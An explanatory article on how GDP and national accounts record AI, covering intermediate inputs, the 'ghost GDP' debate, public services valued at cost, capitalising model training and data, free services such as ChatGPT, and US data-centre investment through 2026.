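When a firm replaces a service it buys with cheaper AI, GDP does not fall by itself, because the service is an intermediate input whose cost is already included in the price of what the firm sells. SemiAnalysis imagines a firm that stops paying an outside provider $10,000 for a human-resources service and does the same work itself with $10 of AI, and concludes that GDP falls by $9,990. But if the firm makes furniture and sells $100,000 of it to households, and it doesn't change its prices, households still spend $100,000 and GDP is the same. The provider loses $10,000 of revenue, the furniture maker gains $9,990 of profit, and the AI company gains $10 of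 revenue. Nominal GDP would fall by $9,990 only if the furniture maker passed on the whole saving in lower prices, and real GDP would then be unchanged.

Coyle and Poquiz want statistical agencies to find out which AI services businesses buy. Current surveys tend to lump these purchases together with other software, and many AI tools are included in products such as Microsoft 365. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI, but such surveys don't usually measure how much firms spend on it.

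In her *Review of "Making AI Count"* (2025), the economist Carol Corrado thinks existing statistics are more useful than this suggests. She points out that AI is already part of the software that firms buy and develop, and that the accounts record this software as investment. In research with three colleagues, she found that software and software research accounted for about half of the growth in US labour productivity outside farming from 2017 to 2024. That figure covers all software, so it doesn't isolate the effect of AI. She also expects total factor productivity to reflect the costs that AI saves. Coyle and Poquiz object that this measure gives little insight into what caused the growth.

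For GDP as a whole, Corrado has the stronger case, because payments between businesses cancel out. If statisticians missed the taxi firm's $15 payment for AI, they would credit the firm with $80 of value added instead of $65, but the household would still have spent $100. The details Coyle and Poquiz want matter more for working out which industries AI is changing and whether it is replacing workers or other inputs.

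### "Ghost GDP"

If wages turn into profits, someone still has to buy what the economy produces. *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* (2026), an essay published that February by the investment research firm Citrini Research, describes a scenario in which this goes badly wrong. The essay, which Brady (2026) described in *Fortune* as viral, is written as a memo from June 2028. Citrini developed the idea with the entrepreneur Alap Shah and presents it as a scenario, not a prediction. The firm uses the term "ghost GDP" for production that the official statistics record but that "never circulates through the real economy". Its example is a cluster of AI chips in North Dakota that does the work of 10,000 office workers in Manhattan but, unlike them, doesn't buy anything.

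In *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) replies that there is no such thing as ghost GDP. The taxi trip counts towards GDP because someone paid $100 for it, and all of that money became income for someone. Albrecht applies the same reasoning to the chips in North Dakota, since any revenue from the chips goes to their owners. In Citrini's scenario, the workers' share of GDP falls from 56 to 46 percent. In a $28 trillion economy, Albrecht's figure for the United States, this would transfer about $2.8 trillion a year to the owners of capital. The owners could spend the money, or save it and help finance investment, which is also part of GDP.

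Citrini's figures for a typical company add up in the same way. The company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. Of the $30 million its workers lose, $15 million goes to AI suppliers and the rest goes to the company's owners or, if it lowers its prices, to its customers. In the scenario, technology companies also spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. An economy like that would produce fewer restaurant meals and holidays, and more chips, buildings and power equipment.

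However, the accounts don't ensure that owners will spend or invest their extra income. Albrecht's *Never Reason from an Accounting Identity, Redux* warns against drawing causal conclusions from an identity. If owners hold on to the money and nobody else spends more, firms sell less and cut production, and GDP falls. This happens in Citrini's scenario, where real GDP has shrunk for two quarters in a row by mid-2027. The accounts would record an ordinary recession, with lower output and income.

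Imas has calculated how bad such a recession could be. In his simplest model, firms produce only what people want to buy:

GDP = baseline consumption ÷ (1 − average share of an extra dollar that people spend)

Suppose workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar they receive, and owners spend 20 cents. At first, workers receive 60 percent of all income, so average spending per extra dollar is 62 cents. Baseline consumption, which doesn't depend on income, is 38, so GDP is 38 ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 100. Then AI reduces the workers' share to 5 percent, and average spending per extra dollar falls to 23.5 cents. Prices drop by 30 percent, but baseline consumption rises only to 40 because people already have nearly all they want. GDP falls to 40 ÷ (1 − 0.235) ≈ 52, even though the economy could now produce far more.

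This model assumes that none of the owners' savings pay for investment. Imas also tries a version with investment, and output still falls if interest rates can't go low enough for firms to use the savings. But he thinks a contraction is unlikely, because the workers' share would have to collapse, the owners would have to find nothing new worth buying, and governments would have to let it happen. A blog post, Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026), suggests a milder problem, which is that regions with energy and data centres could become much richer and workers might be slow to move there.

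Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, conclude that whether AI causes a slump or a boom may depend on policy. In their model, AI raises productivity but causes a slump if the central bank doesn't respond, because income moves from workers, who spend all of it, to capital owners, who spend less. If the central bank keeps the economy at full employment, AI causes a boom, with investment rising first and consumption later. Inflation is likely to rise early on, and later even cutting interest rates to zero may not be enough. Because the central bank may not manage alone, Fornaro and Wolf also recommend employment subsidies or cuts in labour taxes. They don't predict a slump. Their paper supports the concern about weak demand, but in the slump they describe, output itself falls.

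### Public services that become cheaper

Unlike taxi trips, most public services have no price, so the accounts value them at cost. The UN Statistics Division reports that the 2025 edition of the international rules applies this method more consistently. The method can mislead when AI reduces costs. Suppose a government office spends $60 on staff and $20 on materials to process a benefit claim, so the claim adds $80 to GDP. AI costing $15 then replaces the staff, and the office can process a claim just as well for $35. Nominal GDP falls by $45, as it did when the taxi fare dropped, but no fare shows that the service has become cheaper. Statisticians will record a 56 percent fall in real output if they measure it by the inputs used, but no change if they count claims.

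Countries use different methods. Britain's Office for National Statistics, or ONS, surveyed them in 2022 with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The table gives examples from the survey.

| | Mainly count output, such as pupils or treatments | Mainly measure inputs, such as staff hours or costs |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Sweden, UK | Canada, Japan, South Korea, Spain, US |
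| Health care | Australia, France, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, UK | Austria, Canada, Poland, South Korea, Spain |
| Administration and defence | None | Nearly all countries, including the UK and US |

About 81 percent of the countries count output directly in education, but only 32 percent do so in health care. The United States, Germany and Japan mainly divide health spending by the prices of health services, much as they would for a market product. The output of administration and defence is harder to count because it isn't clear, for example, whether firefighters produce more when they attend more fires or whether the service is being ready. Britain counts the output of some activities in this group, including fire protection, prisons and legal aid.

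Government accounts for about 11 percent of US GDP, so cutting the cost of public services by a tenth could look like a loss of roughly 1 percent of GDP, even if the public got the same services.

When statisticians count output, they usually weight each activity by its cost. If they classed claims processed by AI as a separate activity, each would count for $35 instead of $80, and a switch to AI would again look like a fall in output. A count can also miss improvements in quality. If an AI tutor helps pupils learn more, the number of pupils stays the same. According to the UK Statistics Authority's *The Quality Adjustment of Public Services* (2023), the economist Tony Atkinson recommended in a 2005 review that such counts be adjusted for quality, and his review influenced the international rules of 2008. Those rules permit the adjustment, but under the later European rules, statisticians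 should not make it. Coyle and Poquiz think this matters for AI because its benefits in public services come mainly from making them more effective, not from providing more of them.

The pandemic provided a partial test of how much the choice of method matters. It was the reverse of automation, since many public employees stayed on the payroll while schools and clinics provided less. ONS's *How different countries have measured the output of public services* (2022) reports that Britain and Australia both count pupils, but Britain adjusted for remote learning and recorded a large drop in education output, while Australia made no adjustment and recorded little change. An OECD working paper, *Comparability of economic growth estimates during COVID‑19* (2025), found that differences in method affected comparisons of health care between countries, but found no such effect for education or total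 growth. The errors could be larger if AI permanently removed much of the cost of public services.

### A chatbot instead of a professional

Work can also drop out of GDP when households start doing it themselves. SemiAnalysis gives the example of a simple will, which might cost $150 from a lawyer and 50 cents with AI. If a family writes its own will with a chatbot, its spending on legal services falls by $150, and GDP includes only the 50 cents. If the chatbot is free, household spending includes nothing for the will. The family still has a will, but drafting it is now do-it-yourself work, which falls outside the production boundary.

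The will was a final purchase, unlike the furniture maker's human-resources service, so GDP falls at first. The family now has $149.50 to spend on something else. If it buys a garden bench, and the lawyer finds other work worth as much as the bench cost to make, nominal GDP returns to its old level, even though the family now has both a will and a bench. Coyle and Poquiz warn that measured output could fall while people become better off, although they accept that total output may eventually rise as the economy adjusts.

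The figures for lawyers who keep their jobs can be misleading too. If clients use chatbots for simple documents, lawyers are left with the difficult cases, and their average fee rises. SemiAnalysis argues that statisticians might then record higher inflation and lower output. A price index that tracked the fee for the same document would avoid some of this error, but it would still leave out the fall from $150 to 50 cents for families who stopped using a lawyer.

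AI could also move work in the opposite direction. If a family rents a robot to do the cleaning they used to do themselves, the rent adds to GDP, and somebody has to manufacture the robot.

Some statistical offices publish separate estimates of what households produce for themselves. SemiAnalysis cites an estimate from the UK's Office for National Statistics that put this output at 63 percent of the country's measured GDP. These estimates usually multiply the hours people spend on unpaid work by the wage of someone paid to do the same work. Coyle and Poquiz point out that this method assumes people do most of the work. If a chatbot cuts the time a family spends on its finances from five hours a month to one, the recorded value of that work falls by 80 percent, even though the family completes the same tasks.

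## How are intangible assets and free services counted?

Companies that develop or use AI spend heavily on things that last, such as trained models and collections of data. Whether this spending adds to GDP depends on whether statisticians class it as investment or as a running cost. Suppose a firm sells households $100 million of translations a year and spends $10 million training an AI model for its own use. The training budget includes $6 million for its engineers' pay and $4 million for electricity and rented computers.

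| $ million | Training as a running cost | Training as an investment |
|---|---|---|
| Translations sold | 100 | 100 |
| Model made for own use | 0 | 10 |
| Bought inputs | 34 | 34 |
| Firm's value added | 66 | 76 |
| of which wages | 50 | 50 |
| of which profit | 16 | 26 |
| Suppliers' value added | 34 | 34 |
| GDP | 100 | 110 |

In the first column, statisticians "expense" the training, treating it as a cost of producing translations, so GDP is what households pay for the translations. In the second column, they "capitalise" it. They treat the model like a machine the firm has built for itself, value it at what it cost to make, and add $10 million to investment. Nobody has bought the model, so the extra $10 million appears as profit. Highfill and colleagues explain that BEA records the assets firms make for themselves this way, under gross operating surplus.

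Both columns describe the same engineers, computers and translations. GDP is $10 million higher in the second, although the computers are the only physical goods in either. GDP counts the model in full, however quickly it goes out of date, because it is a gross figure that does not subtract the value assets lose as they age. If the firm has to train a replacement two years later just to keep up with its rivals, GDP counts that spending too.

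### From software to data

Over the past three decades, statisticians have reclassified more and more spending as investment. BEA began to count software as investment in the late 1990s and research and development in 2013, according to *Toward Economics Statistics On*, a BEA working paper about data (Santiago Calderón, 2026). BEA also counts original films, recordings and books as investment.

The US accounts already treat most model training as investment. Highfill and colleagues do not regard AI as a separate type of asset, but BEA counts the research behind AI algorithms, and the software that contains them, as investment. The recorded value of research includes the cost of the computing it uses, so it covers training runs. Korinek and McKelvey also class training as investment in their "AI GDP". *Counting AI*, a Brookings policy article, instead says the accounts treat most of what firms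 spend on models, data sets, prompt libraries and new ways of working as a current expense. That is largely right for data and working methods, but too sweeping for models.

The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, again changes what is counted. The UN Statistical Commission adopted it in March 2025, and the UN Economic and Social Council recommended it to member states that June in a resolution, *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025). A draft chapter, the United Nations' *Digitalisation*, gives the detailed rules on AI and data.

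Under the draft rules, an AI system is a special type of software and belongs to the asset class "Computer Software, including Artificial Intelligence Systems". The drafters encourage countries to publish the AI part as a separate "of which" line. A robot that contains AI still counts as equipment. A licence to use an AI program for more than a year is generally an asset, while a shorter subscription is a service and, for a business, an intermediate input. Some AI programs improve with use. Statisticians won't record this learning as investment, because it costs little, but they may assume that such programs last longer.

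Data counts as an asset if an organisation records, organises and stores information digitally and will use it in production for more than a year. Santiago Calderón gives the example of sales records. A shop creates them to fulfil orders, so they do not count automatically, but they can if the shop keeps them to plan its deliveries or prices. Most organisations produce data for themselves and never sell it, so statisticians will value it at what it cost to produce.

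Training data normally counts separately from the model, because a firm may use it again. If the translation firm spent $2 million of its $10 million on collecting and labelling texts, the accounts would show $8 million of software and $2 million of data. The Inter-secretariat Working Group on National Accounts' *Improving the visibility of Artificial Intelligence in the national accounts* recommends this split to avoid counting the data twice. The group acknowledges that, as a side effect, a model that a firm sells may have a higher recorded value than an identical one it keeps, because the selling price also has to cover the cost of the data.

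The new AI line will make AI easier to see in the accounts, but it adds little or nothing to GDP because AI already counts as software. Recognising data as an asset does add to GDP. *2025SNAについて* (2025), a summary of the new standard by Japan's Cabinet Office, lists data, but not AI, among the changes that affect GDP.

Harper and Bese Goksu (2025), in *Strategy for Implementing 2025 SNA and BPM7*, give 2029–2030 as the target for countries to adopt the 2025 System of National Accounts (SNA), and expect EU countries to start in 2029. They accept that timing will vary, and some countries have yet to adopt the previous edition, from 2008. Japan's Cabinet Office reports that Britain and the EU were among those worried that budgets were tight and that countries would be hard to compare if they switched at different times.

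### BEA's work on AI and data

Nobody can currently look up how much AI the United States produces. Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) point out in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) distinguishes three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking in its detailed tables but has no category for AI alone. BEA could build a "satellite account", a supplementary set of figures like those it publishes for tourism, but it would first have to decide whether producing AI includes making chips, software, computing services and research, and possibly building data centres. The choice affects how physical the industry looks, because an account that covered chips and buildings would show a lot of manufacturing and construction, while one limited to software and research would show almost none.

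Limited data also makes AI hard to measure. Official trade figures mix AI chips with other chips. A 2019 government survey found 2,590 companies that spent money on AI research, but later surveys have not asked about it consistently. Highfill and colleagues expect that new government data collection would take many years.

BEA has made more progress with data assets. Santiago Calderón estimates what American organisations spend on producing data for their own use. For each occupation, he multiplies the number of employees by their average pay and by the share of their work that involves producing data. The share is 90 percent for data entry keyers, 60 percent for database administrators and 30 percent for accountants. He bases the shares on the skills requested in online job adverts, and reduces them to avoid counting work that BEA already records as research or software. He then scales up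 the total to cover other costs, such as computers and bought services.

By this method, investment in data rose from $205 billion in 1997 to $875 billion in 2024, equivalent to about 3 percent of GDP. Including it would have raised economic growth between 2002 and 2024 by only 0.07 percentage points a year. Counting a new asset raises the level of GDP in every year, but it raises growth only if investment in that asset grows faster than the rest of the economy. Real investment in data grew by about 4.5 percent a year, a little over two points faster than GDP. Because that investment is equivalent to only about 3 percent of GDP, the gap adds about 0.07 points to growth.

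Counting data as an asset also changes the explanation of growth. Samuels, Santiago Calderón and Garner (2026), in *The Impact of Capitalizing Data on Productivity Growth in the U.S.*, find that it raises the contribution of information technology assets to GDP growth by about a third. BEA's *Research Spotlight* reports that it slightly lowers total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that inputs can't explain. Some of the growth previously attributed to greater efficiency came from using data that hadn't been counted as an asset.

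These figures depend heavily on what statisticians count as investment in data. A British survey of around 400 firms estimated this investment at about 10 percent of market-sector output, about three times BEA's estimate as a share of GDP. The survey covered private firms rather than the whole economy, and it included some work on extracting insights from data, while BEA excludes analysis.

An asset's cost, like a public service's cost, is a poor measure of how useful it is. Coyle and Poquiz note that training data becomes more valuable as the models that use it improve, although its cost stays the same. They see a similar problem with films and songs that AI can produce for almost nothing. If AI makes a film for $50,000 that is as popular as one that cost a studio $50 million, the AI film adds only a thousandth as much to investment when both are valued at cost.

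### Brands, training and reorganisation

Economists have argued for a much wider definition of investment. Carol Corrado, Charles Hulten and Daniel Sichel set out the best-known version in *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (2009). For them, any spending that gives up consumption now in order to have more later is investment, whether or not it produces a physical object. They sort intangible assets into three groups:

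- Computerised information, such as software and databases.
- Innovative property, such as research, designs and artistic originals.
- Economic competencies, such as brands, staff training and better ways of organising a firm.

National accounts now include much of the first two groups and almost none of the third. Brookings cites an estimate that US accounts left out about $800 billion of business spending on intangibles in 2003, along with more than $3 trillion of accumulated assets. The gap was larger then because BEA had not yet started counting research as investment.

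The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, also uses a broad definition that includes brands and organisational capital. Channels Television's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026) reports WIPO's finding that intangible investment grew by 5.5 percent a year in real terms between 2020 and 2025, compared with 3.2 percent for tangible investment. WIPO thinks AI first affects physical investment, such as data centres and chips, but that its lasting effect will come mainly through software, data, research and the reorganisation of companies.

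Reorganisation is the hardest of these to measure, and leaving it out can distort productivity figures for years. Suppose 100 office workers process 1,000 insurance claims a week. Their employer takes ten of them off claims for a year to redesign the work around AI, and output falls to 900. Recorded productivity drops by 10 percent, although the ten are building something useful. After the redesign, all 100 work on claims again and process 1,300 a week. Recorded productivity rises by 44 percent. The whole rise appears in the statistics as greater efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier work.

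Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson named this dip and recovery the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper of that name. They estimate the hidden investment from share prices. If investors value companies at far more than their recorded assets, and the gap is larger at companies with more computers, the gap may reflect training and reorganisation that the accounts missed. After adding the hidden investment that accompanied computer hardware and software, they estimate that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official level.

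Share prices are an imperfect guide, because they also rise when a company gains market power or when investors are too optimistic. The theory is also easy to misuse, because an early fall in productivity could mean either that companies are making valuable hidden investments in AI or that the technology isn't working. Telling the two apart requires later output or direct evidence of how employees spent their time.

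### Software and half of US productivity growth

The estimate, mentioned earlier, that software and software research account for half of recent US productivity growth comes from this line of research. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, study American businesses outside farming, where output per hour grew by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. They add together two effects:

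contribution of software = (software industries' share of output × growth in their total factor productivity) + (software's share of income × growth in software per hour worked)

The first term is the "production effect", the gain from making software more efficiently. Software industries accounted for a little over 6 percent of output, and their total factor productivity grew by 5.6 percent a year, which contributed 0.37 percentage points. (The figures don't multiply exactly because the published averages are rounded.) The second term is the "use effect", the gain from giving workers throughout the economy more software to work with. About 6.9 percent of income went to software assets, and the amount of software per hour grew by nearly 10 percent a year, which contributed 0.67 points. Together the two effects contributed about 1.0 point out of 2.0. Between 2012 and 2017, software contributed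 0.4 points out of 0.8.

Bontadini and colleagues estimate that software made up 45 percent of all US business research spending in 2022, including research on software that is part of other products, such as cars. They also had to include some unrelated activities, such as newspaper publishing, because the official figures group them with software publishing.

They argue that AI already shows up in these numbers, since it is a kind of software and can be used to produce more software. But most of the period came before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and they accept that only further research could establish whether advances in AI caused the acceleration.

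Bontadini and colleagues expect AI to affect growth sooner than earlier technologies did, mainly because software production is already a large industry. Steam engines improved quickly between 1760 and 1800, but the industry was so small that steam added only 0.01 percentage points a year to British productivity growth, and only 0.29 points a year between 1830 and 1860. Software production is already about 4 percent of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engine production reached about a century after its introduction. They estimate that AI could eventually add as much as 1 percentage point a year to productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe.

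Growth accounting identifies what caused output to rise, not what the extra output consisted of, so none of this means that half of the growth was in intangible products. Investment in intangible assets can lead to more physical goods, more services or more software. For example, if a carmaker uses better software to run its factory, the software contributes to the use effect, but the factory produces more cars.

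### Services with no price

Free services are harder to count because they have no price. According to Coyle and Poquiz, about 15.5 million of ChatGPT's estimated 400 million weekly users subscribed to its standard paid service in May 2025, so roughly 96 percent paid nothing.

Suppose an AI company buys $1 million of electricity to answer questions from users of its free service. The value added of the electricity company and its suppliers rises by $1 million, but the AI company's falls by the same amount because it has bought more inputs without selling anything more. GDP is therefore the same as if nobody had asked a question. When advertising pays for a free service, the advertiser's payment is an intermediate input, and the accounts include its cost in the price of whatever the advertiser sells.

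The 2025 standard leaves free services out of the main GDP figure, although its draft chapter offers an additional account that includes them. Coyle and Poquiz list several ways to value these services. Statisticians could count what a free service costs to provide, or apply the price of a similar paid service. The first method would add the $1 million of electricity to household consumption, which would at least show that households had received something. The second probably overstates the value, because paid versions usually offer more and many free users would not pay for them.

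A third method is to ask people how much money they would accept to give up a service. Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and several colleagues used it in 2019 to develop a measure called GDP-B, where the B stands for benefits. In the experiments, researchers offered Facebook users a payment to give up the service for a month, varied the amount from person to person, and enforced some of the choices to make the answers realistic. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017. In a larger survey without enforcement, the median respondent wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues calculated that including Facebook alone would have raised US growth by 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year.

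In a 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article, Collis and Brynjolfsson later applied the method to generative AI. Users wanted an average of about $98 to go without it for a month. With roughly 82 million American users, that comes to about $97 billion for 2024, equal to around 0.3 percent of GDP.

The main objection is that such figures can't simply be added to GDP because they measure consumer surplus, the difference between the most a person would pay for something and what they actually pay. If a hungry person would pay $5 for a loaf that costs $1, the surplus is $4, and GDP includes only the $1. Adding the full benefit of Facebook while counting bread at its market price would make Facebook look far more important than it is. Counting the surplus on everything would be consistent, but food, clean water and medicine would dominate the total. People who are offered money to give up a service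 can also name a sum larger than their income, so their answers for different services may add up to more than they could afford to pay.

Supporters of GDP-B reply that they want to measure changes in benefits, not total benefits. When bread gets cheaper, the price index falls and real GDP reflects much of the gain to consumers. A new free service has no earlier price for comparison, so real GDP misses the gain from its arrival. Supporters argue that a good index should count that arrival as a fall in price, from the level at which nobody would have used the service to zero.

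This is a sound argument for measuring the gains from new services, but it applies to new paid products as well as free ones. Surveys of what users would accept to give up a service also leave out costs to other people. Brookings gives the example of writers and artists whose work AI companies have used for training without payment. For these reasons, GDP-B is more useful as a separate measure of how well off people are than as a correction to GDP.

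## Is the AI boom of 2025 and 2026 adding physical things?

The AI boom is adding both physical things and intangibles. Companies are building data centres and filling them with chips, servers, and power and cooling equipment. They are also writing software, doing research and selling AI services. In the US national accounts, the buildings, equipment, software and research count as investment.

Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, estimate the cost of a data centre per server rack, where a rack is a cabinet with 72 of Nvidia's AI chips.

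| | Cost per rack ($ million) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack | 3.00 | 67% |
| Electrical systems | 0.53 | 12% |
| Cooling and ventilation | 0.38 | 8% |
| Building | 0.24 | 5% |
| Land | 0.12 | 3% |
| Other | 0.24 | 5% |
| Total | 4.50 | 100% |

Apart from the land, most of this money buys things that somebody has to make or build, but a dollar spent on data centres buys relatively little material. Two-thirds of the money goes on a cabinet that takes up less than a square metre of floor, and part of the cabinet's price pays for chip design and Nvidia's profit. The same $3 million would build several houses, which need far more concrete and timber.

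### Computers and software in 2025

Carpinelli and her colleagues, economists at the Bank of Italy, define technology investment as the sum of three items in the accounts: computers and related equipment, other information-processing equipment, and software. This definition covers more than AI, since it includes ordinary office laptops and payroll programs. The table gives real growth at annual rates.

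| 2025 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and related equipment | 103.7% | 61.7% | 46.1% |
| Other information-processing equipment | 42.5% | −12.7% | −13.7% |
| Software | 18.8% | 26.6% | 3.1% |
| All technology investment | 36.1% | 19.7% | 5.4% |

Annual rates make the rise in computer purchases look larger than it was. Purchases grew about 19, 13 and 10 percent within each quarter, which compounds to a still extraordinary 48 percent in nine months. The number of machines didn't necessarily grow that much, because the accounts treat a faster server as a larger quantity of computer equipment, as they do with laptops.

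Investment in software grew more slowly than investment in computers, but companies spend about three times as much on software, so the two contributed similar amounts. On average over the three quarters, computers added 2.3 percentage points to the annual growth rate of private fixed investment, and software added 2.0. All other private fixed investment, including housing and factories, shrank slightly in each quarter.

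Much of the equipment was for AI, according to company accounts. A group of large technology companies spent $245 billion on capital investment in 2024 and more than $275 billion in the first nine months of 2025. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Microsoft, Amazon and Google's parent company, Alphabet, said most or nearly all of their planned spending was for data centres and related infrastructure.

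### Servers made in other countries

Suppose an American company buys a $3 million rack from a factory in Mexico. US investment and imports both rise by $3 million, so the purchase doesn't change US GDP. The rack is now a physical object in Virginia, but making it added to GDP in Mexico, where workers assembled it, and in countries such as Taiwan, where a factory made the chips. US GDP does include the work of the builders and electricians who installed it.

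Subtracting imports greatly reduces the contribution of technology investment to GDP growth. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that in the first quarter of 2025, this investment added more than 1 percentage point to the annual rate of growth before they subtracted technology imports, and almost 0.3 points afterwards. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. They conclude that technology investment accounted for around 20 percent of GDP growth over the nine months, although their rounded quarterly figures imply about 15 percent. Either share is large for spending that makes up about 4 percent of GDP. Both are far below the 92 percent that the economist Jason Furman attributed to information-processing equipment and software in the first half of the year, but his figure is a share of the growth in demand, which includes spending on imports.

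Server imports nearly doubled in dollar terms compared with the first nine months of 2024. Most came from Mexico and Vietnam, and Mexico's exports of AI-related products now rival its exports of car parts.

The net figures may be too low, for two reasons. First, some imported computers probably went into warehouses or homes, so subtracting them all from business investment exaggerates the foreign share. Imports of computers rose at an annual rate of 236 percent in the first quarter, more than twice as fast as investment in them, and the Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), a Washington think tank, notes that businesses and consumers were rushing to import goods before new tariffs took effect. Second, Carpinelli and her colleagues warn that the accounts may miss some of what American companies earn by designing chips that foreign factories make.

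### What the data centres sell

Once a data centre is running, the balance between countries changes. The server may be foreign, but the computing it provides counts as American output. In October 2025, cloud companies quoted rents of between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for a rack of the kind in the first table. Running one costs about $0.2 million a year. Even at the lowest rent, the $4.5 million investment would pay for itself in about eight months:

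4.5 ÷ (6.6 − 0.2) ≈ 0.7 years

Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that the payback period is about a year. The margin of error is wide because large customers negotiate discounts, some chips fail or stand idle, and cloud companies have other overheads. They infer that a year's sales from the new data centres could add about as much to GDP as the centres cost to build and equip.

That conclusion depends on who buys the computing. Computing adds to GDP directly if a household pays for a chatbot, a foreign firm rents an American server, or an AI company trains a new model, since training counts as investment. If a carmaker uses it to run a production line, it is an intermediate input. The Bank of Italy economists assume that final users buy a large share, because most other businesses have only begun to adopt AI. Korinek and McKelvey think businesses use most of it as an intermediate input.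 No data can settle this yet. The rents may not last, since they reflect a shortage of computing that the new data centres should ease.

Value-added figures by industry give some support to the idea that American growth from AI comes largely from services. In the second quarter of 2025, three technology industries contributed 0.69 percentage points to GDP growth. Computer systems design contributed 0.38 points, and data processing and internet publishing 0.14. Computer and electronics manufacturing contributed the other 0.17, about a quarter of the total. These industries also do plenty of work unrelated to AI, so the split is only a rough guide.

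### The third quarter of 2026

A year later, investment in equipment was still growing quickly. BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), published in October, reports that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent. Lichtenberg's *A 3.4% GDP print hides a 'haunted' housing market* (2026) and Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) give the growth rates of the main components.

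| Third quarter of 2026, first estimate | Annual rate of real growth |
|---|---|
| Information-processing equipment | 37.4% |
| Industrial equipment | 24.7% |
| Software | 9.6% |
| All business investment | 12.7% |
| Consumer spending | 3.8% |
| Housing investment | −3.3% |

Physical equipment was therefore growing much faster than software. Some of the industrial equipment may also have been for data centres, because that category includes transformers and other electrical gear. The 37.4 percent is for information-processing equipment, a wider category than computers, so it isn't directly comparable with the 2025 rates for computers.

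Much of this equipment again came from abroad. Lichtenberg reports that BEA based its estimate for information-processing equipment mainly on import data. Trade as a whole subtracted 3.3 percentage points from growth, as imports rose and exports fell. In Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026), the economist James Hamilton concludes that AI investment made a big contribution to growth before imports are subtracted and a more modest one afterward. Growing stocks of unsold goods added 1.6 points. Those goods are physical, but companies can't keep adding to their stocks indefinitely.

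In November, BEA revised third-quarter growth up to 4.3 percent, but the revision gives little evidence of more equipment. According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), software accounted for much of the change in investment, mainly because of new producer price data. BEA found that software prices had risen less than it first thought, so the same spending counted as more software. The revised growth rate for software must be above 9.6 percent, but not mainly because companies spent more on it.

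BEA revised nominal growth up by 0.6 percentage points, from 5.6 to 6.2 percent, and real growth up by 0.9 points, so about a third of the revision to real growth came from lower estimates of inflation. Households did buy more goods than BEA first estimated. These included medicines and petrol, but also software, which BEA classes as a good when households buy it.

IANS does not list equipment or housing among the main changes, so the wide gap between them probably remains. BEA may still revise all these figures. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Calls for Probe After U.S. Q3 GDP Growth Revised to 4.3%* (2026), the next estimate is due on 23 December, and the first revision has changed the growth figure by an average of half a percentage point since 1999.

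Investment must keep rising to add to GDP growth. If a company installs 1,000 racks this year and 1,000 more next year, it will have twice as many racks, but its investment will contribute nothing to growth in the second year. GDP growth could therefore slow while the number of data centres keeps increasing. Economists at Goldman Sachs wrote in October that "we are passing the peak impulse from the AI boom". *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites a running estimate from the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta of 2.9 percent growth in the fourth quarter.

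### Computers that cost more

For decades, computer prices fell, so the volume of computers grew faster than spending on them. The AI boom has raised prices, so spending now grows faster than volume. Baker (2026), in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, notes that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026, as demand for chips soared.

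The 37.4 percent growth in information-processing equipment is a real figure. If all such equipment rose in price as fast as computers did, companies' spending on it grew at an annual rate of about 55 percent:

1.374 × 1.131 ≈ 1.55

About a third of the growth in spending would then have gone to higher prices. Technology companies don't adjust the dollar totals they announce for rising prices, so those totals overstate how fast the amount of equipment is growing. If prices rose at this rate for a year, a company with a fixed budget would end up buying almost 12 percent less.

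The price index could be wrong. Carpinelli and colleagues note that AI servers are hard to price, because buyers often have confidential long-term contracts and each generation of chips performs much better than the last. If the index doesn't capture all of that improvement, prices rose by less than 13.1 percent and real equipment growth was even faster.

### Are data centres replacing houses?

Building data centres might not increase total construction if it takes workers and money from other projects. Rainey writes that investment in data centres "squeezed out home building", but offers no evidence. Baker makes a fuller case, pointing out that investment in structures other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025 and that housing construction has fallen in six of the last seven quarters. Businesses in several parts of the country report that they can't find construction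 workers. Real investment in other types of equipment had barely risen in two years, even though investment in industrial equipment jumped.

AI could also displace other construction by raising interest rates, since companies that borrow heavily for data centres compete with other borrowers. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose by about 1 percentage point over the year to October 2026, and mortgage rates rose by slightly more. Baker reports that most observers blame AI spending for most of the rise in bond yields, but he isn't sure they are right. Yields may instead have risen because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own interest rate higher.

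The timing doesn't fit the interest-rate argument well, because most of the rise in mortgage rates came in September and October 2026, after housing construction had been falling for most of the previous year and a half. The labour shortage also has other causes, and Baker mentions the deportation of construction workers. Causation could also run partly the other way, with weak demand for houses leaving more builders free to work on data centres.

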